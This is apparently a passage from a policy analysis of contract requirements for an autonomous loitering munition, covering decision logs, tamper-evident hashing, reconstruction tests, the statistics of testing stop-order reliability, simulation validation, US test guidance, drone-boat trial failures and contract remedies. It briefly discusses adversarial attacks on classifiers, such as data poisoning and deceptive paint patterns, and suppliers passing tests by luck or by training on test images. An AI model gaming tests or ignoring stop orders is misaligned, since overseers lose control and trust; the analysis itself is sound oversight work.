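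Civilian rules offer little that a weapons contract could copy. The EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires logs for traceability but doesn't define the term, and *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the logging duty has been delayed until December 2027. Carmakers must trace their vehicle software from end to end, but *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) finds no equivalent requirement for robots and drones. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) finds broad agreement among regulations that records need timestamps, protection against tampering, the context of each decision and the identity of whoever made it. None of these regulations specifies a data format that covers all four, so the munition's contract would have to specify one.

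### The Patriot battery without a recorder

On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, traces the failure to a timing error in the battery's computer. The computer lost a little precision whenever it converted its clock count for a calculation, and the error grew the longer the battery ran. After 100 hours the error was about a third of a second, and the radar searched for the Scud 687 m from the right place.

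Patriot had no built-in recorder. US commanders had access to portable ones but didn't use them, because they thought a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the US Army learned from their data that the radar's search area had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. At that rate, Patriot would stop tracking Scuds after about 20 hours.

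Army officials corrected the software but didn't use the data to work out that limit, because they assumed nobody ran a battery for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The commanders' fear of a shutdown was reasonable, and a buyer can test for it. Testers could fly the munition with the recorder on, off, full and broken, and check that it behaves the same way each time. Someone also had to analyse the recordings, which a contract could cover by making the supplier report any trend that would eventually breach a requirement. Without recordings, a buyer can't be sure even of the weapon's successes. GAO's second report that year, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), concluded that the data needed to judge how well Patriot had performed did not exist.

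### Saving the record of a weapon that destroys itself

If the munition's decision record, which covers everything in the table except images and screen recordings, takes up 2 kilobytes a second, 30 minutes of it takes up 3.6 megabytes. Video at 2 megabits a second would take up 450 megabytes over the same period, 125 times as much. Both would fit on a cheap memory card, but the munition destroys the card when it attacks, usually in enemy territory and perhaps while the enemy is jamming its radio.

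The control station survives, though, and it can store the order, the software versions, the screen recording and everything the munition manages to transmit.

The order of transmission matters because jamming creates a backlog. After ten minutes without a link, the munition has 1.2 megabytes of decision records waiting, which would take about 5 seconds to send once a 2-megabit-per-second link returned. The video from the same ten minutes would take another ten minutes, even if the munition sent nothing else.

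The munition should first send a summary of perhaps 200 bytes, giving the time, the munition's position, the target's position, the classification, the confidence and a reference number for the commander's order. This takes 1.6 seconds even on a link of only 1 kilobit a second. A compressed still image of the target might come next, at 20 kilobytes, followed by the rest of the decision record and then the video. The munition should also store everything on board, since the army can recover the full video from any munition that lands without attacking.

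The contract could prohibit the munition from beginning a dive until the station has confirmed receipt of the summary and the image. This would prevent few additional attacks, because the munition already needs a working link to give its operator time to intervene.

Data from the munition's last seconds is harder to save. Records may still reach the station after jamming has blocked orders to the munition. But hills may cut the signal as the munition descends, and it may never send the data from its final second. Another munition overhead could relay the signal. A crash-proof recorder would have to survive the warhead's explosion, and the enemy might find it first.

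### Detecting tampering

Anyone who might be blamed for an attack has a reason to alter the log. Engineers can make changes detectable with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if someone alters even one bit of the file. Each second's entry in the munition's log could include the hash of the entry before it. If someone then removed or edited an entry, the hash in the next entry would no longer match. At 32 bytes a second, the hashes would add less than 2 per cent to the size of the decision record.

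But a person who controls the whole log could rewrite it and recalculate every hash, so someone else has to hold a copy of the hashes. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to inspection. The state keeps the full record of an attack, while the box stores only the record's hash and the time of the attack command. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes.

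The record would include what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes from physical keys held by the operator and the commander. A second box on the weapon would record the time of firing. If the weapon fired before the command left the console, the command can't have caused the attack.

Gubrud and Altmann designed this for a treaty that would ban weapons like the munition, so they assume that a person orders every attack. For the munition's veto design, the boxes could instead seal the commander's order before launch and the screen recording during the attack. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving who gave a command is difficult, and an operator could lend a key to a colleague. A hash also can't show that a record was accurate when it was sealed. If false satellite signals cause the munition to calculate a position 500 m from its real one, the box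 will seal the wrong position.

### Testing the logs by reconstruction

An inspector could tick off every field in the log and still not know whether an investigator could use it. A better test is to have people who weren't there work out what happened. The criterion might read as follows, with invented figures:

> The buyer shall select 45 engagements from the trials without telling the supplier which. At least 15 shall be engagements in which jamming cuts the radio link during the dive. An independent team that did not watch the trials shall receive only the logs held at the control station and the supplier's manual. For each engagement, the team shall write an account of who authorised the mission and within what limits, which software and model versions were running, how the munition classified the target and with what confidence, what the operator's screen showed, and which orders the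 operator sent and the munition received. While the link is working, no more than 1 per cent of the decision record shall be missing, and no gap shall exceed 1 second. All 45 accounts shall pass. An account passes if it identifies every person, version, classification and order correctly, gives every time to within 0.5 seconds, and gives every position to within 20 m when satellite navigation is working. "Unknown" counts as an error, except for events on the munition after jamming cut the link.

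If all 45 pass, the army can be 90 per cent confident that the logs would support a correct account of at least 95 per cent of similar engagements. For the 15 jammed dives alone, the figure at the same confidence is only 86 per cent (0.858^15 ≈ 0.10), so an army that expects heavy jamming should include more jammed dives.

The testers withhold the data in the munition's onboard memory from the team, because in a real attack there would be none to recover. They compare the team's account with the range's tracking data, camera footage of the operator's screen, and observers' notes of who pressed what. They should also plant problems, such as an edited file, a borrowed key or a change of operator halfway through a dive.

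No outside instrument can measure how the munition classified a target, so testers have to take the original images from the onboard memory and run them through an archived copy of the same model. If the new label differs from the logged one, something is wrong with the log, the images or the archive. This check works only if the development records identify exactly which model the munition was running.

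Stumborg and colleagues ask whether people without technical training can understand the logs' data descriptions. The team should therefore include a military lawyer as well as engineers. If the engineers have to phone the supplier to reconstruct an engagement, the logs fail the test.

### What happened, why, and who is to blame

Suppose the log shows that the munition classified a lorry as a tank with 93 per cent confidence. Investigators still wouldn't know why. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* points out that the opacity of learned models complicates evaluation after an incident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers of AI agents log reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected. The munition's image classifier produces no such trace, and an explanation written later might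 not reflect the real cause. The contract can at least require the image and the model to be kept, so that engineers can test possible causes.

Blame requires more than a record or an explanation. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) says accountability requires identifiable people, a way to question them and possible consequences, with records in support. Boulanin and Bo (2023) explain in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* that states agree machines can't be held accountable for violations of the laws of war, and that not all harm to civilians is unlawful. Even with a perfect log of the strike on the ambulance, a court might therefore still have to decide whether the commander took feasible precautions.

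The Pentagon cleared the Vincennes crew despite their mistakes, according to Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

Investigators were harsher on the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024 and narrowly missed another. The ship's identification equipment had been failing, and the sailors on watch didn't know it was out of action. Investigators still judged the decision to fire wrong given the "totality of information available" to the captain, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A log can help establish what information was available, but investigators also have to ask what the captain believed.

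### Keeping the logs and letting people read them

Stumborg and colleagues ask whether the army keeps logs beyond the statute of limitations for any crime that might have occurred. The International Criminal Court's treaty sets no time limit for prosecuting war crimes, so a cautious army would keep its logs indefinitely. Storing them would be easy, since the decision records and video from 1,000 munitions would take up about 454 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The army would also have to keep every version of the model, or nobody could repeat the classification. The EU's rules for civilian AI are a poor guide here, since *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* finds that they require technical documentation to be kept twenty times as long as logs.

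The strongest objection to detailed logs is that they could help an enemy. Anyone who read the munition's logs would learn how far away it can recognise a tank, which camouflage fools it and how long it can keep flying without satellite navigation. An enemy might get the logs from an unexploded munition, a hacked archive or evidence presented in open court.

Encryption mostly deals with the first danger. The munition can encrypt its log with a key that cannot decrypt it, while the army keeps the key that can. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme reduces the other dangers, because the state keeps the record secret and reveals verified details of an attack only when an inquiry needs them. Gubrud and Altmann expect a thief who stole the inspectors' database to find only "strings of gibberish". That is slightly too optimistic, since the time stamps would reveal how many attacks happened and when.

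Suppliers also have secrets, and *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes decision logs that independent reviewers can check against safety specifications without seeing the model's internal values or its training data. Such reviewers could establish that the munition attacked outside the square, but they couldn't repeat the classification. An investigator with a security clearance would also need the model to do that, and the contract would have to give the army the right to hand it over.

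Selective disclosure still lets the state choose what to disclose. The hash proves that a record exists and exposes any alteration, but the state can refuse to produce the record.

The American strike on the girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how long outsiders may wait to learn how a target was chosen. Within weeks, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the Maven Smart System, software that helps staff choose and process targets, had identified the school as a target, and whether a person had verified it (Military Times, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026). Maven isn't an autonomous weapon, but a good log should make it possible to answer both questions within hours. In July, lawmakers were still demanding the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).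 By late September, the Pentagon had not released its report, though officials said it had been all but complete for several months (Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026).

The same article says an intelligence analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. No log on a weapon would have shown this. If a munition's commander draws the square from an old map, the log will show only that the munition stayed inside the square. The army's own staff, not the supplier, would also have to record the source and date of the information behind each order.

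## How much can testing prove before the weapon is accepted?

A good log helps investigators only after a loitering munition has hit the wrong vehicle. Before accepting the weapon, the army wants evidence that such attacks will be rare and that operators can stop them. Most of that evidence comes from trials, which prove less than buyers tend to assume. Ruling out a rare failure takes hundreds of flights, and conditions in combat will differ from those the testers chose.

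### How many stop orders to test

Suppose the contract requires the munition to obey at least 99 per cent of the stop orders that reach it in time. Testers send a stop order in each of n dives, and the munition obeys every time. If its true reliability is R and the dives are independent, the chance of this perfect score is R^n. For 95 per cent confidence, the supplier needs enough dives to bring that chance down to one in 20:

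> R^n = 0.05

For R = 0.99 the formula gives 298.07, so the supplier needs 299 dives. It would need 230 at 90 per cent confidence, the level used in the munition's other criteria.

| Reliability to show with 95 per cent confidence | Dives needed if none fails | Dives needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

As a rule of thumb, after n dives without a failure, the army can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Lowering that limit to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many failure-free dives. At 20 dives per working day, the 299 needed to show a rate below 1 per cent would take three weeks, and the 2,995 needed for 0.1 per cent would take about seven months.

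A test that allows no failures can also reject good munitions. A munition that fails to obey one stop order in 1,000 has a tenth of the failure rate the contract allows, but it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 dives. If the test has 473 dives and allows one failure, the chance of rejection falls to 8 per cent. The buyer and supplier have to choose between these tests before the first dive. If the supplier can start with 299 dives and extend the test to 473 only after a failure, a munition that is exactly 99 per cent reliable will pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

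The number of test dives needed hardly depends on how many munitions the army buys. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of one contest. Even if every test flight destroyed a drone, 299 flights would use up 0.5 per cent of that order. The same test would hardly be practical for an army that wanted 50 munitions.

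### Why trials with people count for less

The formula assumes that each result is independent of the others. This is rarely true of people, because an operator who misses one wrong attack is more likely than a colleague to miss another. If 20 operators each do 15 trials, the 300 results provide less information than 300 independent trials would.

Statisticians describe the similarity between one operator's results with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if an operator's results are no more alike than anyone else's, and 1 if each operator always gets the same result. With m trials per operator, the formula is:

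> Effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4, so the 300 trials carry about as much information as 125 independent ones.

The divisor is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of an operator's total score, a measure of how widely that score would vary if the army repeated the test. When trials are independent, good and bad luck partly cancel out, and the variance of the total is m times that of a single trial. When trials are correlated, each of the 15 shares some of its luck with the other 14, which raises the variance of the total to m + m(m − 1)ρ times that of a single trial. Dividing this by m gives 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

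Extra trials with the same operators soon add little information. If the 20 operators did 100 trials each, the 2,000 results would be worth about 183 independent ones, and more trials with those operators could never raise that figure above 200. The army would learn more from 60 operators doing five trials each, which is still 300 trials but worth about 214 independent ones.

If all 300 trials with the 20 operators succeeded, the army could claim a reliability of about 97.6 per cent, not 99. This figure is approximate because the formula is exact for the variance of an average but not for the chance of a perfect score. Failures may also be concentrated in a few people. If one soldier in 20 has misunderstood the stop procedure, there is a 36 per cent chance that a random sample of 20 operators will include no one who has made this mistake. In that case, testing those 20 for longer won't reveal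 the problem.

The army would have to estimate ρ from a pilot test, and it should not assume that ρ is zero for machines either. If the supplier flies the same ten munitions in one calm week, a warped wing or a quiet radio band could affect many of the 299 dives in the same way.

### Conditions that nobody sampled

A test result holds only for the mix of conditions in the test, and this is a bigger problem than sample size. Suppose the munition obeys every stop order except when it faces a jammer that records the control station's signals and plays them back. Against that jammer it obeys 80 per cent of orders. If the jammer is present in six of the 299 dives, the munition still has a 26 per cent chance of obeying every stop order in the test (0.8^6). An enemy who discovered the weakness would put such a jammer beside every tank, and one stop order in five would then fail.

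Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impossible. Four kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain, four states of the target vehicle, three levels of light and three kinds of jamming make 576 combinations. Showing 99 per cent reliability separately in each would take more than 172,000 dives.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, gives combinatorial testing as an example of a modern method. Testers choose a small set of trials that together cover all the interactions they care about. In this example, 16 well-chosen dives can include every possible pair of conditions, such as snow with a muddy tank, and 64 can include every set of three. This efficiently finds faults that appear whenever two conditions coincide. But one dive per pair can't measure how often an occasional fault occurs,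 and the 16 dives could miss a fault that needs snow, mud and darkness together.

Learned software makes it harder to decide which conditions matter. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a 2023 ethics paper, points out that testers can try only a fraction of the settings in which any weapon may operate. With AI, they are also less able to generalise from those settings or predict how the weapon will fail elsewhere. Testers who know how a radio works can expect it to behave at 7 km much as it did at 6 and 8 km, but they might not guess that a classifier can handle both light and heavy snow and still fail on melting snow.

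### Simulation, live trials, attack and proof

No single method covers both rare failures and unexpected conditions, so buyers combine several.

| Method | What it can establish about the stop order | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the munition should respond in thousands of combinations, including dangerous ones | Anything the simulation's designers left out or got wrong |
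| Live trials | How often real munitions obey in the conditions flown | Rare failures and other conditions |
| Deliberate attack | That a particular weakness exists | How often an enemy would find and use it, and whether others exist |
| Formal proof | That a model of the software obeys a rule in every state it can reach | Whether the model, sensors and hardware match the proof's assumptions |

In a deliberate attack, specialists try to make the weapon fail. US operational testers must include attempts to corrupt an AI system's training data, deceive its sensors and extract information from its model. If a team finds a paint pattern that makes the weapon mistake a bus for a tank, a single bus proves the weapon can make that mistake. If the team finds nothing, the army knows only that this team failed in the time it had. The contract should therefore specify the effort, for instance six weeks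 for four specialists with full access to the model, so that a supplier cannot meet the requirement with a brief test by a weak team.

A formal proof uses mathematics, usually with a computer's help, to cover every case instead of a sample. For example, a simple model of the circuit that arms the munition's warhead needs the seconds since launch, up to 1,800, and three yes-or-no facts: whether the link is working, whether the sidecar is sending its permission signal, and whether the warhead is armed. That makes about 14,400 possible states. A computer can follow every permitted change from one state to the next and check that none leaves the warhead armed without the signal.

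That proof would be stronger evidence than any number of flights could provide, but only about the model. If the real clock freezes, the proof no longer applies. Engineers also cannot prove that the munition attacks only tanks, because nobody can write an exact mathematical definition of a tank in a camera image. Proof makes sense for small, simple parts such as timers and fuzes, and trials make sense for the rest.

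### Checking the simulation itself

A computer might run 100,000 simulated dives overnight. If the simulated radio never drops an order, all 100,000 will repeat the same mistake.

The Pentagon therefore requires three checks before testers rely on a simulation. Verification establishes that the simulation works as its designers intended. Validation establishes that it represents the real world well enough for its purpose. Accreditation is an official decision to accept it for a particular use. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the test plan has to describe how all three will be carried out. *MCA* also calls for tests that push a system at least to the limits of its expected missions.

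Counting failures is a poor way to validate a simulation of a reliable weapon. If the simulation predicts that 99.9 per cent of stop orders will work, sixty live dives without a failure would be consistent with that prediction but also with a true reliability of barely 95 per cent.

Testers learn much more from measuring how far each munition misses the target than from counting passes and failures. If the munition starts to turn 4 seconds before impact, the simulation might predict that it will miss by an average of 45 m, with a standard deviation of 8 m. Testers would record this prediction before flying, so that nobody could adjust it afterwards. With that much variation, they could estimate the real average to within about 3 m from 30 live dives. If it turned out to be 32 m, the engineers would know that the simulation was wrong, even if all 30 munitions had missed by at least the required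 20 m.

Testers would repeat the comparison in strong wind, under jamming and at the shortest permitted warning, keeping some live results out of the data they used to tune the simulation. But agreement on average distances would still not validate the simulation for rare software faults, because a computer crash stops the munition from turning at all rather than making it turn slightly late.

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* favors data from real conditions when the risks are especially high, partly because such data gives commanders and operators better grounds for trust. For the munition, the army might accept simulations as evidence of the shape of its turns but require live tests to show that the warhead disarms.

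### What an update does to earlier results

The 299 dives are evidence about the software that flew them. When the supplier changes that software, the army has to decide how much of the evidence still applies.

The effects of some changes are easy to trace. A new colour scheme for the operator's map can't affect the fuze if the two share no software, although it could affect how quickly operators notice a target. A change to the radio software could affect every stop order. Retraining the image classifier is harder to assess because it can change thousands of internal values at once. The Department of Defense manual warns testers that training on the same data several times can produce different models.

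After each update, engineers could list the requirements that depend on the changed parts and repeat the tests for those. They would also repeat a short set of essential tests, in case the list was wrong. These would cover the stop order and, as Fasano and Silva propose, the fixed prohibitions, such as the one on leaving the square.

For a retrained classifier, the engineers could run the old and new models on the same withheld images and examine every disagreement. Suppose each model makes 200 errors on 20,000 images, so both score 99 per cent. If they share only 50 errors, the new model has fixed 150 old mistakes and introduced 150 new ones, which the overall score would not show. If 100 of the new errors involved lorries in snow, the testers would know to plan their next flights over lorries in snow.

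Frequent updates also give the supplier more chances to pass by luck. A munition that is exactly 99 per cent reliable has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 dives without a failure. If the supplier submits ten versions that are no better, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The contract could limit the number of attempts, or require the supplier to report failed attempts and explain what it changed. The army would also need fresh test images, because a supplier that learns which images its model got wrong can train on similar ones.

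An update can change the weapon so much that the old test results no longer apply. Moving the weapon to a new environment can also make them invalid. A munition that passed its tests in Germany's fields and forests would need new recognition tests before an army used it in a desert.

### What the US guidance requires

The December 2024 manual gives US testers a fairly detailed method but few numbers. The Department of Defense separates the data developers use to train and tune a model from an independent set that they must never see. The independent set must share no examples with the training and tuning data, represent real operations, and include unfamiliar cases. It should also grow over time.

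Testers have to examine the whole system as well as the model, including whether users can predict what the system will do and react when it behaves unexpectedly. They must also explain why their evidence supports conclusions about the full range of intended operations. They have to plan how to monitor the weapon after it enters service, detect changes in the data it receives, and return to an earlier software version if performance gets worse.

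The manual also covers contracts. Testers are to work with the programme manager to get access to the supplier's training data, models, training methods and safety documents. It makes sense to demand this access before signing, because a supplier has little reason to hand over its training data for free afterwards.

The manual sets no minimum number of trials and no pass mark. That is reasonable in a document that covers systems ranging from mine-hunting boats to missile defence, but it means each programme has to justify its own figures. The manual also concentrates on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. It doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for its actions, though the department has promised to extend it once test methods for these mature. The manual would probably cover the munition's classifier,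 but it might not cover a flight controller trained in a simulator, through reinforcement learning, to evade missiles.

Two Department of Defense guidebooks cover the earlier, developmental stage of testing. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (February 2025) stresses repeated testing as a system and the plans for using it develop together. The subjects it lists for testing include emergent behaviour, which is unplanned behaviour that arises when parts interact, and "calibrated trust", which means that people rely on a system about as much as its performance deserves. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) deals with systems in which human operators play little or no part.

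General test policy does not yet reflect this approach. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations, including that the Pentagon require early involvement of testers, repeated testing and continuing user feedback. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five and rejected one.

### What published trials look like

Real trials of autonomous systems are often much messier than the munition's 299 dives. In July 2025 the US Navy tested drone boats from rival companies Saronic and BlackSea off the coast of California. Reuters reported that one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, another hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. In a separate test weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water, but he was rescued and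 declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents were caused by software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside companies. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract of almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

In another exercise, in May 2025, the Navy was launching 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, software made by the defence company Anduril, when the boats rejected their inputs and idled. Crews spent the night towing them to shore. The Wall Street Journal reported this in November 2025, in an article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of an "extreme risk to force" if nobody corrected the software's configuration. The Navy said it had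 handled the exercise safely.

Anduril replied that the failures in recent press reports were a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. This is a fair point about development, where engineers should want to find failures. But neither the accidents nor the thousands of tests establish how reliable the boats were. The reports of the drone-boat tests don't give the information needed to judge that, which includes how many runs the Navy made, in what conditions, on which software version, and how many succeeded.

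They do show why testers should examine the whole system. The boats' hardware and the autonomy software came from different companies, and something went wrong between them. Both products could have passed if the contract had only required testing each one separately.

A Swedish trial comes closer to the loitering munition. In January 2026 a drone from a BAE Systems programme flew over a snowy test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that people had set the limits beforehand and that a pilot stood by but did not intervene. Taken alone, one success in one attempt shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the drone works at least 5 per cent of the time. The flight also provides no evidence about whether anyone could have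 stopped the attack, because nobody tried.

Small samples are a problem for other weapons too. The US Navy tested a new long-range version of a radar-hunting missile three times in fiscal year 2025, and only one test succeeded, according to FlightGlobal's *US Navy aviation programmes face persistent challenges, DOT&E reports*. If those three shots were a random sample, they would be consistent with a reliability anywhere between about 1 and 91 per cent. Most test sites are also too small for the missile's range. Its main operational test is due only after the Navy declares it ready for initial use, so the Navy could be relying on the missile before it has the results.

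The US Air Force is testing its new uncrewed combat aircraft in phases, which lets testers deal with basic faults before they attempt harder missions. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), an aircraft built by General Atomics fired a missile over the Mojave Desert in a test announced on 1 December 2026. An Anduril aircraft had undergone a similar test in July, and a validation event was due later in December.

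### Fewer independent testers

The figures on the radar-hunting missile come from an annual report by the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals such as rifles jamming in Vietnam, to have someone outside the armed services judge whether their weapons worked. It reviews the services' test plans and reports its findings to the defence secretary and Congress.

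In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists its authorised civilian posts by unit, totalling 89 that month, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Other accounts start from different totals, and lawmakers citing GAO's briefing slides put the earlier figure at 126. The office oversaw 265 weapon programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025, a fall GAO attributes to several factors.

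The cuts also ended the office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose researchers wrote the study on measuring situational awareness. Staff lost access to the institute's central store of test data for about two months, according to a GAO finding that two Democratic lawmakers quoted in a letter to Hegseth published in August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Some staff took on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know.

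Supporters of the cuts have a case too. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundancy, and GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. The armed services still run their own tests. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. But second opinions are especially valuable for a weapon like the munition, because without them the service that wants it quickly would also judge whether 299 dives in good weather were enough.

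The office might not oversee a cheap munition at all. By February 2026, its oversight list covered only 15 of about 110 efforts on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route, which is meant for rapid prototyping and fielding. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that this route falls outside the office's formal mandate and that GAO asked whether Congress should add it to that mandate.

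Congress has pushed back through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. In their letter, the lawmakers argue that the department is not meeting this requirement. The office has recovered from 30 civilian posts to 45, but as of January that left it with about half the posts in GAO's table for May 2025.

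Outsiders have also lost access to the results. By the end of July 2026 the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) relays an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That risk is real, particularly when a report names the conditions in which a weapon fails, but the office could withhold those details and still publish how many trials it observed and how many succeeded. Without at least those counts, the public cannot check an announcement of success.

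### Are pass marks misleading?

Some people will conclude that a numerical pass mark does more harm than good. "The munition obeys 99 per cent of stop orders" sounds like a fact about how the weapon behaves in war, but it is an inference from a few hundred dives that testers arranged. A minister may repeat the figure without the test conditions, and a supplier may design for the test rather than the battlefield. CNAS (2025) warns that technical performance measures may not correspond directly to operational performance, and recommends that programme offices keep revising their measures with testers and operators.

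*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* goes further and suggests that states may have to give up on precisely quantifying the risks of AI-enabled weapons. They would instead accept some risk of failure and focus on making systems fail "gracefully", without causing harm. For the munition, that might mean disarming whenever its two position estimates disagree. The paper still holds that states have a moral duty to test such weapons rigorously before using them.

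A tester can measure how reliably the weapon fails gracefully by making the position estimates disagree and counting how often the warhead disarms. So the paper's advice mainly changes what the army should test, and the army still needs a pass mark.

Leaving out an uncertain number usually means relying on a promise that is just as uncertain. In April 2025 the Navy unit that bought the drone boats publicly praised a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's vessels as "a major step forward", and the accidents followed within months. If the unit had published the number of runs and the sea conditions, readers could have judged how far the success was likely to extend.

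Pass marks are easiest to justify for functions such as the stop order, where testers can create most of the relevant conditions and agree on what counts as success. They are harder to justify for target recognition, because the enemy can keep inventing new disguises. The army should therefore treat the pass mark for target recognition as a minimum for entering service and keep testing afterwards with new images and attacks.

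The army can also limit how far anyone generalizes from the test results. The acceptance certificate could list the software version, the number of trials and failures, and which conditions were tested and which were not. Commanders would at first use the munition only in conditions where it had passed, and the army would add others as it gathered evidence. If the munition had not been tested in snow, the control station could require the commander to acknowledge this before a winter launch, and store the acknowledgement with the order.

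## Who can enforce the requirement after the contract is signed?

Suppose the loitering munition fails to obey 12 of the 299 stop orders in its acceptance test. The contract allows no failures, so the munition has not passed. But the army has ordered 2,000 of them at $50,000 each, its brigades need them, and the supplier promises to fix the fault in a software update next spring. The army must decide how hard to press the supplier, and the contract determines what it can threaten.

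### What the army can do to the supplier

Under standard US terms for a fixed-price purchase, the army can reject munitions that don't meet the contract, make the supplier repair or replace them at the supplier's expense, or accept them at a lower price. If the supplier doesn't correct the fault, the army can end the contract for default, often after a written warning that allows at least ten days to fix it. The supplier may then have to pay the extra cost of buying similar munitions elsewhere.

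The army loses most of this power once it accepts the weapon. Unless the supplier gave a warranty, the army can generally reopen the matter only if it finds fraud, a gross mistake amounting to fraud, or a hidden defect that a reasonable inspection would have missed. For example, a munition might obey every order in the test but ignore some in combat, when an enemy jammer replays old signals. The army would call this a hidden defect, and the supplier would reply that the testers could have tried such a jammer. The contract would avoid this argument if it included a three-year warranty against ignored stop orders and listed jammers of this kind among the operating conditions.

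Withholding money works best if the army holds back more than the correction costs. If all 2,000 munitions need a better radio at $4,000 each, the supplier has to spend $8 million. An army that has already paid $95 million of the $100 million price in instalments can withhold only $5 million, so the supplier might prefer to lose that and leave the fault uncorrected. The contract could instead make 15 per cent of the price depend on passing the control tests, which would let the army withhold $15 million.

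Governments often fund risky development work under a different kind of contract, in which they reimburse the supplier's costs and the supplier promises its best efforts, not a working product. If the munition failed a test under such a contract, the army would usually pay for the correction too, but the supplier would earn no extra fee for it. The army therefore has the least financial leverage during development, when changes to the operator's controls are cheapest.

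Ending the contract is the harshest remedy, but the threat is often the least believable, because the brigades would get no munitions until another company could make them. Also, if a court later decides that the supplier was not in default, US rules normally treat the termination as one for the government's convenience, and the government has to pay for the work already done. An army that ended a contract because the munition did not allow "appropriate" judgment would probably face years of argument over the word. It would have a much stronger case if it could show that the munition had ignored 12 orders in a test that both sides had agreed to beforehand.

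### How the army loses its leverage

The army can also excuse the supplier by granting a waiver, which allows delivery of a product that misses a requirement, or by relaxing a threshold so that the same product passes. Either may be sensible, but relaxing one threshold can create pressure to relax another. If the manager lets the break-off delay grow from 5 seconds to 8, the operator's time to decide in a 30-second attack falls from 19 seconds to 16. To give the operator the 20 seconds that the intervention criterion requires, the munition, which dives at 40 m/s, would have to report its targets from 1,360 m away instead of 1,240 m. If it can't recognise tanks at that distance, it has to give up attacks, and the manager has a reason to cut the 20 seconds as well.

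The army can lose the right to enforce a requirement if it informally accepts products that don't meet it. In 1972 a US court ruled against officials who had accepted dishwashers without automatic detergent dispensers under a series of contracts and then suddenly insisted on the dispensers. If the army accepted three batches of munitions with slow radios, the contractor might make the same argument about the fourth. The contract could require every waiver to be in writing, name the batch it covers and expire on a set date. The army could also let only the officials who approved the weapon waive control requirements, since a programme manager who is running late has a reason to grant waivers. The board that the January 2026 memorandum created to waive requirements could still bypass these limits.

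An army that buys a ready-made product mostly gets the seller's design, and often the seller's quality checks and software licence too. If the munition's radio can't receive signals, a contract clause about stop orders won't change that. The army has the best chance of enforcing the requirement before it places its main order, when it can buy ten munitions, test them and refuse to buy more if they fail. It can also require new tests whenever the seller changes the software.

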